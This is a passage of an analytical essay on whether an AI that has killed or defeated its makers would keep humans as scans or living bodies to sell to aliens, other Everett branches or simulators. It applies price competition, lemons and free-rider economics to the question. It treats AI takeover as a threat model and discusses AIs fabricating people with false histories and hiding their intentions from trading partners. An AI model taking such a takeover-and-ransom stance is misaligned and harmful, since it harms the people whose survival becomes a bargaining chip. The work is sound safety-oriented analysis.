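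Substitutes that evolved separately would still not be humans. Greenblatt thinks that if a pandemic killed all humans, primates or other close relatives would very likely evolve into an intelligent civilization again. A buyer that started with apes might therefore get something fairly familiar, but it would first have to obtain the apes. A buyer that started with microbes might wait four billion years and get a species much less like humans, such as intelligent squid.

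Evolution also involves a lot of suffering. Matolcsi proposes a rule that everyone a simulator creates should end up glad to have been created. He would prefer to fill his simulations with actors or with humans and animals that have no experiences, and would otherwise give the inhabitants an afterlife good enough to make up for what they went through. A buyer who wants real people can't use actors. If it followed Matolcsi's rule, it would have to give an afterlife to everyone who suffered during evolution, so substitutes would cost it more than they would cost a buyer who did not care about the suffering.

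### Records from a shared history

A human civilization that survived in another branch could do much better. It has human genomes, most of our history, and living versions of many of the victims. If the branches separated 35 years before the takeover, a victim who was 50 at the time has a counterpart who shares the first 15 years of their life. The survivors could scan the counterpart and run as many copies as they liked.

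The copies would lack the victim's last 35 years, perhaps including a marriage and children, and most victims under 35 would have no counterpart. Soares concedes that it is easier to argue that someone with your genes and childhood will wake up somewhere than that you will, but he does not think it is honest to tell people on that basis that they won't really die. He recalls a friend who tossed a quantum coin for a treat, lost, and mourned that a different person would eat it. If someone can feel that way about a split a few seconds old, many people would see a counterpart from a split 35 years ago as a substitute, though a much better one than a stranger.

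Letters, videos and medical records could fill some of the gap. In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Turchin and Chernyakov include rebuilding a mind from stored data about the person among the methods they consider compatible with current science. But the data about a victim's last 35 years exist only in the branch where the takeover happened, and the seller controls them. An alien that met the seller could perhaps buy the archives without the people, but survivors in another branch could not get them.

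### Guessing a mind

Someone without any of these records could still try to recreate a person by chance. *Resurrection of the dead via multiverse-wide acausal cooperation* starts from a thought experiment that Almond published in 2006. A technician loses the file containing someone's brain scan and writes a program that makes a new mind from the output of a quantum random generator. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, every possible file appears in some branch, including an exact copy of the lost one.

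This is little comfort to a relative who wants John back, because in nearly every branch the relative sees noise or a stranger. A record of *N* bits has 2^*N* possible values, so matching it by chance takes about 2^*N* tries on average. Ten bits take about a thousand tries and 20 take about a million. At 266 bits, it takes more tries than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

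Suppose the buyer turned every star it could reach into computers. By the estimate mentioned in the dispute over peaches, eight tons of matter could perform 10³⁹ operations per second. If each of the 4 × 10²⁰ stars had the mass of the Sun, and each guess took only one operation, the buyer could make about 3 × 10¹⁰² guesses in a billion years, enough to match about 340 bits, or a text message of 43 characters. A scan of a human brain would need at least a bit or so for each of its something like 100 trillion connections between cells.

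However, much of a scan is predictable, and *N* should count only the unpredictable part. *You Only Live Twice* lists this as one problem with Almond's machine, since most features of a mind come from a single life history and do not vary independently. The machine would also produce damaged minds and non-human ones. The proposed remedies are to start from a general model of the human mind, to use stored data about the person so that only unknown details are random, and to randomize simulated life histories instead of finished minds.

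These remedies help a great deal, but not enough for an exact match. Even if records and a good model of human nature supplied all but a billionth of 100 trillion bits, 100,000 bits would remain, and the buyer can guess only about 340 bits. A buyer who wants exact individuals therefore has no practical alternative to the seller's scans.

Some buyers would accept less than an exact match. People forget things every day without becoming someone else, and someone who knew the original could compare the new mind only with their own memories of that person. A model with the right genes, voice and stories might match those memories, and so would a vast number of slightly different models. A buyer who wants to feel that a friend is back could be content with any of them. That isn't enough if the buyer wants the friend's own unrecorded thoughts and memories to continue. Only a buyer who already had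 the scan could check for those, and that buyer wouldn't need to guess at them.

Turchin's most ambitious remedy is for experimenters in different branches to trade resurrections. In a comment to Soares, Turchin accepts that a random file has almost no chance of being the right person. But similar experimenters in other branches would also be making random files, and the stranger who appears in one branch is the person somebody wanted in another. If everyone agreed to look after whoever appeared, each possible person would wake up somewhere. The relative in the thought experiment would still never see John, but could believe that someone else was looking after him.

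This might console a relative who cared only that John lived. The scheme, though, revives possible people, who vastly outnumber those who have lived. Turchin could answer that, under the many-worlds interpretation, nearly every possible person has lived in some branch. But most of those branches would have almost no weight, so most of the effort would go to people who had barely existed.

### Which civilizations really died

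Soares raises the same difficulty against anyone who tries to pay for the dead from far away. Suppose a competent civilization survives in one branch in a billion, and the civilizations in all the other branches die. The survivors could toss 30 quantum coins to choose one of the billion dead civilizations, and spend a millionth of their resources on it. Every outcome of the coins occurs in some branch, so every dead civilization would get something. Soares puts each one's share at a quintillionth of a universe, though his numbers seem to give a quadrillionth, and says this would be enough to keep a civilization running.

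But the survivors have no list of the dead to choose from. They can imagine endless plausible civilizations, only some of which have appreciable weight in the actual branching history. Soares compares the problem to a gas released long ago from one corner of a box. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of the particles now, but very hard to describe one that, like the real arrangement, would gather in the corner again if time ran backwards. Starting the description ten minutes earlier barely helps. By analogy, a buyer who wanted to be sure of picking real civilizations might have to simulate much of the branching universe from the Big Bang onward.

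Physicists and computer scientists measure this kind of ignorance as entropy, which can be counted in bits. A buyer missing one bit has two equally plausible candidates for every real civilization. If it splits its payment evenly between them, half goes to one that never existed. Each further missing bit doubles the number of candidates and halves the share that reaches the real one.

Suppose the surviving and failed universes are equal in size and number, an AI values resources in both equally, and the buyer spends a millionth of its universe. With 20 bits missing, the buyer has 2²⁰ candidates, or about a million, so each real civilization receives about a trillionth of a universe. This is close to Greenblatt's estimate of the resources needed to keep people as uploads.

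| Missing bits | Share that reaches each real civilization | What it would cover, on Greenblatt's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A millionth | Living bodies |
| 10 | A billionth | Probably living bodies |
| 20 | A trillionth | Perhaps uploads |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻²² | Nothing, since it is about a third of a star |
| 1,000 | About 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Nothing |

A payment below the keeping cost might not be completely wasted. Soares suggests an AI could toss quantum coins and spare humanity in only a tiny fraction of branches. With 50 bits missing, the payment in the table would cover uploads in about one branch in a billion.

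The buyer could also spend some of its budget on finding out more. Each bit it recovers doubles what gets through, so it should be willing to spend up to half of its remaining budget on one bit. Soares doubts that this would be enough. He guesses that a distant branch of humanity that spent whole stars on the problem would still be missing more than 50 bits, and he thinks the number could easily be 1,000, even for a mature superintelligence. The comparison with the gas is the only calculation he offers for either figure, and he says he is very uncertain about both.

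The objection also applies to Soares's own shortcut. A buyer who wants to revive real victims without paying anyone also has to know which civilizations were real and what their people were like. The only buyer who avoids this problem is one who would be just as happy with invented people, and that buyer was never likely to pay for real ones.

### Whether the simulated AI has to match the real one

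Survivors who want to pay an AI in another branch also seem to need to know its goals. In a comment Matolcsi quotes, Soares says that some AIs might make paperclips and others giant gold obelisks, and that the survivors would struggle to tell which kind had killed the people in the other branch. Matolcsi answers that they could simulate how such AIs come about and reward each one with what it wants. If the simulations produced each goal about as often as reality does, every real AI would know that AIs with its goals got their fair share of the rewards.

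Matolcsi thinks the entropy objection fails for a similar reason. He asks Soares to imagine a universe with only two AIs. One wants paperclips and lives in the real world, and the other wants corkscrews and lives in an alien simulation. God tells both that they are the only two, and that the simulated one will get ten real planets if it gives up its simulated planet, while the real one will get nothing for giving up its own. If neither can tell whether it is the simulated one, Matolcsi expects both to give up a planet. The aliens would then save the real planet without knowing anything about the AI that controls it.

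Soares replied that the argument depends on God telling them that each is one of two, which a real AI is not told. It has to weigh the chance that it is real against the chance that some simulator happened to pick a world exactly like its own. If the simulators choose from a range of possibilities with *N* bits of entropy, he argued, the second chance is smaller by a factor of about 2^*N*. The AI would be almost certain that it was real unless the simulators ran an enormous number of simulations, and they would not have enough planets to hand over ten in each.

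Matolcsi answered that the AI is as ignorant as the simulators. Suppose half of all civilizations succeed, and each successful one runs two simulations of a takeover. There are then two simulated AIs for every real one, so a young AI that knows only this should think it has a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation. It then learns the strength of gravity on its planet, how many eyes its makers have, and the name of the person who runs the company that built it. As far as the AI can tell, each of these facts is as surprising in a simulation as in reality. The factor of 2^*N* therefore applies to both possibilities and cancels out, leaving the chance at two-thirds.

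Soares was not convinced at first. Another commenter sided with him, arguing that an ideal reasoner prefers simpler explanations and that picking out a simulation inside a branch takes a longer description than picking out the branch alone. Matolcsi thought the two descriptions would be about equally long, since one has to locate Earth and the other the planet with the server. By this time each thought the other was missing the point, and Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on the verdict of judges they both trusted.

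While they were settling the terms, Soares conceded that simulations take place in real branches too, so their physical entropy need not be high, however little the simulators know. The simulators could even wait until a nearby alien species is about to launch a dangerous AI, and use that as their sample. He also accepted that AIs should take the deal even if the simulators' choices are very uncertain, as long as the simulations are convincing and the simulated AIs don't differ predictably from real ones in what they value. AIs as a whole end up with more resources that way, and no single AI can tell which side of the deal it is on.

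The commenter still disagreed, arguing that most worlds simulators might invent would contain some flaw that a perfect reasoner could detect. Soares agreed that in practice it would be hard to make a superintelligence believe it was living early in a real universe's history. If the simulators couldn't do this, their buying power would fall dramatically, except where they used real aliens. The entropy objection therefore remains a reason to doubt how good the simulations would be. Matolcsi reasonably replies that his simulators only have to fool a young AI whose sensors they control.

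If Matolcsi is right, the buyer in another branch doesn't need to know whom it is saving. It can reward any AI that spares its makers, whoever they are, and each real AI already has its own makers around to spare. This also answers Soares's question about the middleman for anyone who wants the original people. To revive them without the seller, the buyer would need trillions of bits of information about each person, whereas the seller only has to leave them alone. The drawback is that the buyer cannot direct its rewards to particular friends, because it rewards every AI that might be in the same position.

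### A buyer who meets the seller

Most of this problem disappears for an alien that meets the seller in space. The alien knows the seller exists, so it does not have to divide its payment among imaginary civilizations, and it can ask what the seller wants in return. Soares prefers this open sale to Matolcsi's simulations.

The AI would still have to keep its scans until a customer arrived, but it would only need to think that some aliens were likely enough to buy, without having to predict which aliens would come or what they would know.

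An alien that wanted the people who had lived on Earth would have to deal with the seller, since computing alone could not recover them. It might not have known that humans existed until the seller told it. Unless it had another source of information about Earth, it would have only the seller's word that the people in the scans had ever lived.

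## Competition among sellers, copying and proof of origin

An alien that had met the AI from Earth might later meet another AI that had defeated its own makers and kept them. If such takeovers are common, a rich civilization could choose among the remains of many species, and the AI from Earth would compete with other sellers.

### Many sellers

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described what happens when sellers of interchangeable goods compete on price. Suppose one AI holds humans, who cost 2 to keep, and another holds a species of intelligent squid that costs 3 to keep. A buyer wants one rescued species, does not mind which, and could make a substitute for 5. If the AI with the squid asks 5, the AI with the humans can ask 4.9 and win the sale. The AI with the squid then asks 4.8, and they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches about 3, below which the AI with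 the squid would lose money. If many other AIs held species that cost 2 to keep, the price would fall to about 2.

An AI that sells people for 2.01 instead of 5 makes almost no profit, but the people live just as they would have at the higher price. A buyer who always wants more good lives would buy every species on offer below 5, since each is cheaper than a population of substitutes. With such a buyer, competition affects how much the AIs earn but not who survives, as long as the price covers the keeping cost.

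Suppose a buyer has a fixed budget of 600 units for rescuing species, and 1,000 species are for sale. It can rescue 120 of them at a price of 5 each, or 300 at a price of 2. If competition lowers the price from 5 to 2, it saves another 180 species, but 700 still go without a buyer, and humans could easily be among them. An AI seller that wanted to be chosen could cut its costs by keeping scans instead of living bodies. Price competition therefore pushes sellers toward the cheapest form of survival that buyers will accept.

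Most of the cost of keeping humans also comes long before the sale. The AI delays its expansion around the time of the takeover, and its customer may arrive hundreds of millions of years later. Suppose the early delay accounts for 1.9 of the 2 units, and storage and delivery for the other 0.1. Once two AIs have lost the 1.9, each would rather sell at 0.2 than not sell at all, so they would undercut each other down to 0.1. An AI that foresaw this would not keep anyone. Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) describes the same problem in railways and electricity, where most of the cost is in equipment. Competition drives the price down to the cost of serving one more customer, which leaves nothing to pay for the tracks and cables.

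Ronald Coase proposed that such industries charge a price in two parts, one for the extra unit and one for a share of the fixed costs. A buyer of rescued species could similarly adopt a policy of paying the full 2 units even when sellers would accept 0.1. This has the same weakness as the survivors' promise in the insurance scheme, since the people are already safe in storage when the payment is due, and the extra 1.9 seems wasted. The policy may work better in acausal trade than in haggling, because the AI would decide whether to keep people by predicting what buyers would pay. A buyer known to hold out for the lowest price would therefore find nothing for sale.

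### Gold obelisks

Rescued species also compete with everything else a rich agent could want. In his 2022 essay, Soares asks why simulators would pay for us "rather than giant gold obelisks". He thinks whatever concern they have is spread over far too many goals. He also argues that distant friends who want flourishing civilizations would mostly buy them where they are cheapest, in universes whose AIs already share their makers' aims. Those AIs would be glad to support more people, so buyers would not need to bribe them with paperclips. If a buyer has no identity premium, these civilizations are probably the toughest competition that rescued species face.

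Soares also expects rival bids for the AI's resources. An AI that wants paperclips would consider any offer of paperclips, and he is not sure that a bid to give its creators a star system would win. The keeping cost rises to match the best rival bid. If somebody would pay 20 to have a star turned into an obelisk, giving that star to humans means forgoing 20, even if the AI would have got only 3 from the star without that bid.

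This is a good reason to doubt that anyone would buy humanity a star, but a weaker reason to doubt that anyone would pay for its survival. An AI can accept two bids unless they are for the same thing. If it had billions of galaxies, it could fill one with obelisks and still store eight billion scans elsewhere. A month's delay would cost it more if it had other customers, because it would have less to sell them, but the cost would still be a tiny share of its income. A bidder who wanted humans dead would be much more dangerous than one who wanted something else, such as gold.

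### A monopoly over particular people

A buyer who wants particular people cannot get them from the AI with the squid. David Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) distinguishes most goods, which people can multiply almost without limit by working more, from a few whose value depends on scarcity alone. His examples of the second kind are rare statues and pictures, old books and coins, and wines from grapes that grow only on a particular soil. The price of a rare statue varies with the wealth and tastes of the people who want it, regardless of what it cost to make.

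Existing humans could belong to either class, depending on the buyer. A total utilitarian would treat them like corn or cloth, which can be reproduced. To Matolcsi, his friends are more like the statues, and the AI that holds them is a monopolist. But being unique is not enough to give something a price. Every pebble on a beach is unique, and Ricardo agreed with Adam Smith that a useless thing has no price, however scarce it is.

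A monopoly over the originals protects only the identity premium, the extra a buyer would pay to get the originals rather than substitutes. If rival AIs sold other species for less than it costs to make substitutes, and a buyer liked those species as much as the substitutes, the effect would be the same as if substitutes had become cheaper. A buyer who wants only one population would still pay its full premium on top of the lower price, but a buyer who always wants more would pay very little above that price.

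The monopoly might also be incomplete. If several AIs took over together, each might have scanned the same people. Two AIs selling the same woman's scan would compete as Bertrand described, and her price would fall to about the cost of making a copy. They would earn more by agreeing that only one would sell her.

The economist John Krutilla brought a similar distinction into the economics of nature in *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967). A 1958 book he co-wrote had compared rival plans for damming Hells Canyon, on the Snake River, by their electricity, flood control and navigation. According to Banzhaf's history of the subject, the book treated the beauty of the wilderness as something outside economic efficiency, which Krutilla later regretted. In the 1967 article, he argued that losing "a grand scenic wonder or a unique and fragile ecosystem" is a real cost of development, because some people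 feel poorer when it disappears, even if they valued only its existence.

Krutilla also thought private markets were good at finding substitutes for scarce materials and energy, but not for unspoiled landscapes, which more and more people wanted. A later review, *Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity*, similarly concludes that technology has eased the scarcity of commodities while natural amenities have become scarcer. If human-like lives are a commodity, advanced civilizations should be able to make them ever more cheaply, but they cannot make more of the people who were alive at the takeover. A buyer that would still pay a premium for those people as it grew wealthier would be paying almost entirely for their identity, much as someone who still buys a mined diamond pays mostly for its origin.

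Krutilla also argues that people who preserve a canyon can still dam it later, but can't restore it once they have dammed it. Someone who doesn't value the canyon today, but might one day, therefore has a reason to pay to keep the choice open. Economists call this option value.

Option value could create demand among buyers who have no identity premium yet. Suppose a civilization thinks there is a one in ten chance that, after long reflection, it will place a premium of 10 on the originals. It should then value keeping them in storage until that point at up to about 1. If storage is cheap enough, Habryka's doubt about whether he would still care about existing people after reflecting is a reason to pay a little now, although such doubt is usually an argument against paying.

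### Selling the same person twice

Unlike a seller of Ricardo's statues, whose stock is fixed, a seller of scans can make as many copies as it likes. Each extra copy brings in money, but the seller could lose most of its pricing power because it can make more.

Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, asked what price a supplier would charge if it owned the whole stock of a good that never wears out. His example, which VoxEU retells, is a single owner of all the land in the United States. If the owner sells only some of the land, at a high price, it can then earn more by selling some of the rest for less. Buyers who expect this will wait. According to the Fraser Institute's account, the monopolist is competing with its future selves, and if it can change its prices quickly, it has to charge the competitive price from the start.

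Suppose three friends of the same woman would pay 100, 40 and 10 for a copy of her, and each copy costs 1 to make. A seller that could commit to one price would charge 100, sell one copy and gain 99. At a price of 40 it would sell two copies and gain 78, and at 10 it would sell three and gain 27. But after selling the first copy for 100, it could gain another 39 by selling one to the second friend for 40, and then 9 more by selling one to the third for 10. If the first friend expects this and is patient, she will wait for the price to reach 10. If there were also many buyers willing to pay less than 10, the price would keep falling toward 1.

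How far the price fell would depend on the buyers' patience and on how fast the seller could cut it. An AI might meet its customers millions of years apart. The richest friend would probably not spend that long without the woman to save 90 units, whereas an alien that wanted her for a museum might wait. Coase's argument therefore applies more strongly to sales to collectors than to sales to buyers who love the person being sold.

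One way Coase suggested for a monopolist to keep its price up is to lease the good. The AI could run the woman on its own computers and charge her friends by the century for visiting her. If it then offered a newcomer a lower rate, its existing customers could cancel and sign up again at that rate, so it would lose money by cutting the price. Leasing is profitable for the AI, but it leaves the woman permanently in the custody of an AI that has no concern for her.

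The AI could also offer a money-back guarantee. If it promised to refund the first friend the difference whenever someone paid less, selling a second copy for 40 would gain it 39 but trigger a refund of 60. The guarantee works only if the first friend would find out about the sale and could enforce the promise. Coase also thought that a monopolist might commit itself to limited production. An AI could do this by erasing the scan in front of the customer, but proving that no other copy existed would be very hard. A buyer who followed Nozick, and so cared about other copies, might refuse to pay much for any scan.

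His remaining suggestion was to make the good less durable. The seller could deliver a living woman who would age and die, in the hope of selling her again a century later. The customer could easily avoid the second purchase by scanning her.

Any customer who can scan her, or who receives a scan, can also sell copies. The AI and that customer would then undercut each other until a copy cost about 1. The AI can therefore count on only one sale at a high price, made before anyone else has the scan. That might be enough, since the richest friend's 100 would cover almost any keeping cost in these examples. But after that sale the next friend can get her for about 1, so each of the three would rather wait for another to buy first.

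### Waiting for somebody else to pay

Buyers who only want humans to exist somewhere are even more tempted to wait, because a single purchase satisfies all of them. Krutilla's lovers of wilderness had the same problem, since people can be glad that a canyon still exists without paying to visit it. Banzhaf notes that Krutilla's argument implied free riding, in which people enjoy the benefits of preservation and leave the cost to others.

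Strong attachment to particular people does not remove the problem, because a buyer who wants them to survive may be content for someone else to pay. Matolcsi, for example, wants his friends not to be killed, and would presumably be delighted if aliens paid for their survival. Only a buyer who wants their company needs to ensure that they return.

Game theorists study this situation as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose two buyers each value humanity's existence at 10, and the AI asks 6. Each would prefer the other to pay, but would rather pay than let humanity disappear. If they cannot coordinate and both behave the same way, the stable outcome is that each has a 60% chance of holding back. Paying then leaves a buyer with 4 for certain, and holding back gives it a 40% chance of 10, which is also worth 4 on average. The chance that neither pays is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

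With *n* buyers who each place a value *V* on humanity's existence, and a price *P*, the chance that nobody pays is:

(*P*/*V*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

More buyers make a sale less likely. The chance that nobody pays rises from 36% with two buyers to 57% with ten, and approaches 60% as the number grows. A lower price makes a sale much more likely. If the AI asked 1 instead of 6, the chance that nobody paid would be 1% with two buyers and would never exceed 10%, however many buyers there were.

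The limit is always *P*/*V*, so free riding matters little when the price is tiny compared with what humanity's existence is worth to the buyers. If each buyer would give up a thousandth of its resources to ensure that humans existed, and the AI asked for a billionth, the chance that they all held back would be at most one in a million. The seller therefore has a reason to keep its price low even without competitors.

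Greenblatt's point that a tiny fraction of willing buyers could be enough also helps here, although he was responding to the worry that nearly everyone would have better things to spend on. Suppose most buyers value humanity's existence at 10 but one values it at 1,000. If that buyer thinks there is even a 1% chance that the others will all hold back, its expected loss from waiting is 10, so it should pay the 6. Greenblatt says in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that some powerful beings very likely care about things like human survival, even if controlling AI is so hard that humanity fails. There may well be more competent aliens, or AIs, that care a small amount.

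This reply seems right for a buyer with a strong preference and enough wealth. It is less convincing if all the buyers have weak preferences, or if each wrongly believes that a keener buyer elsewhere has already paid. Buyers separated by millions of light-years would have trouble checking whether anyone had. They might do better if they reasoned alike and knew it, because a buyer that decided to leave payment to the others could infer that they had decided the same, and would then have a reason to pay a share.

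The seller could also help buyers coordinate by collecting pledges, handing the people over only if the total reached its price, and returning the money otherwise. No buyer would then risk paying for a rescue that never happened, but each could still withhold its pledge and hope the others would cover the price.

### People with false histories

An AI that can charge more for originals has a reason to make fakes. It knows a great deal about humans, so it could invent a woman with a childhood in Lisbon, a divorce and a fear of dogs, and sell her as a survivor of the takeover, which she would believe she was. It could also keep all eight billion real people, add fakes, and offer customers 80 billion supposed originals.

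George Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how such uncertainty can drive good products out of a market, with used cars as his example. A car's owner knows whether it is a bad one, or "lemon", but buyers do not, so they will pay only what an average car is worth. If that is too little for the owners of good cars, they stop selling, the average car on sale gets worse, and buyers offer even less.

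In the earlier example, the buyer who wants one population would pay up to 15 for the existing humans and 5 for substitutes. Suppose this buyer cannot tell the two apart, an honest AI has a keeping cost of 8, and inventing people costs 1.

| Share of offers that are genuine | Most the buyer would pay | Result for an honest AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | Gains up to 7 |
| Half | 10 | Gains up to 2 |
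| One in five | 7 | Loses at least 1 |
| None | 5 | Loses at least 3 |

Once fewer than three in ten offers are genuine, an honest AI does better to keep no humans. Only fakes remain, and the buyer will pay no more for them than it would cost to make its own. No real people are sold, even though the buyer would have paid 15 for them and they cost only 8 to keep. The market for humans could collapse faster than the market for cars, because nobody builds defective cars on purpose. At a price of 10, however, an AI gains 9 on each invented population and only 2 on a real one, so fakes would probably multiply until the honest sellers gave up.

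The collapse depends on the originals being expensive to keep. If keeping them cost 4, an honest AI would still make a profit at 5, even if every buyer assumed that its people were fake. On Greenblatt's figures, scans might cost very little, perhaps not much more than inventing eight billion convincing lives. Living bodies cost more, so uncertainty about origin is a greater threat to them. This uncertainty makes no difference to a buyer who would pay no identity premium.

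Econlib, an economics website, reports that Akerlof saw warranties as one solution to the lemon problem. A warranty on a car works because a bad car eventually breaks down. A well-made false person might never show any sign of being false, so a dishonest AI could promise a refund and never have to pay it. Reputation has the same problem, because an AI's reputation suffers only if somebody discovers the fraud.

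The buyer could look for inconsistencies between people's memories. A wedding with 100 guests gives it 4,950 pairs of accounts to compare, and it could also check the guests' memories of other events they shared with other people. Real memories conflict in ordinary ways, so perfect agreement would be suspicious too. The easiest way for a forger to get all this right might be to simulate the whole society and let its members live through the events. They would then have real pasts, though not on Earth, and some buyers might accept them. A buyer who wanted to reward the AI for sparing its makers would still have been defrauded.

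A preserved Earth, with its cities, its fossils and people whose bodies match its chemistry, would be much harder to fake than a data file. An AI that had kept only scans would have little of this physical evidence. The buyer might also ask to examine the AI's own mind and records. Soares warns in the 2022 essay that an AI has a strong incentive to make itself understandable to a trading partner, and an even stronger one to look understandable while hiding something. An alien at least as capable as the AI might detect the deception.

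The best evidence would come from a source that the AI never controlled. A human colony that left before the takeover might have its own records of the people on Earth. Aliens might have picked up old radio broadcasts, which travel at the speed of light and so stay ahead of any ship the AI sends. But the broadcasts would probably be too faint to read from another galaxy, and most people never appeared in them.

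A deliberate message, like the one Miller and avturchin propose, could do better by including a cryptographic fingerprint, which is a short number computed from a large file so that nobody can feasibly produce a different file with the same number. People could send the fingerprint of a file containing their genomes and diaries. If the AI later produced a matching file, aliens who had received the message would know that the diaries were older than the takeover, unless a superintelligence had broken the mathematics. The match would not prove that the woman in the scan had written one of the diaries, because the AI could have created her based on a real diary.

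Matolcsi's simulators would not need this evidence. They can see whether a simulated AI has spared its people or replaced them, and an AI that has really taken over never has to prove anything to them.
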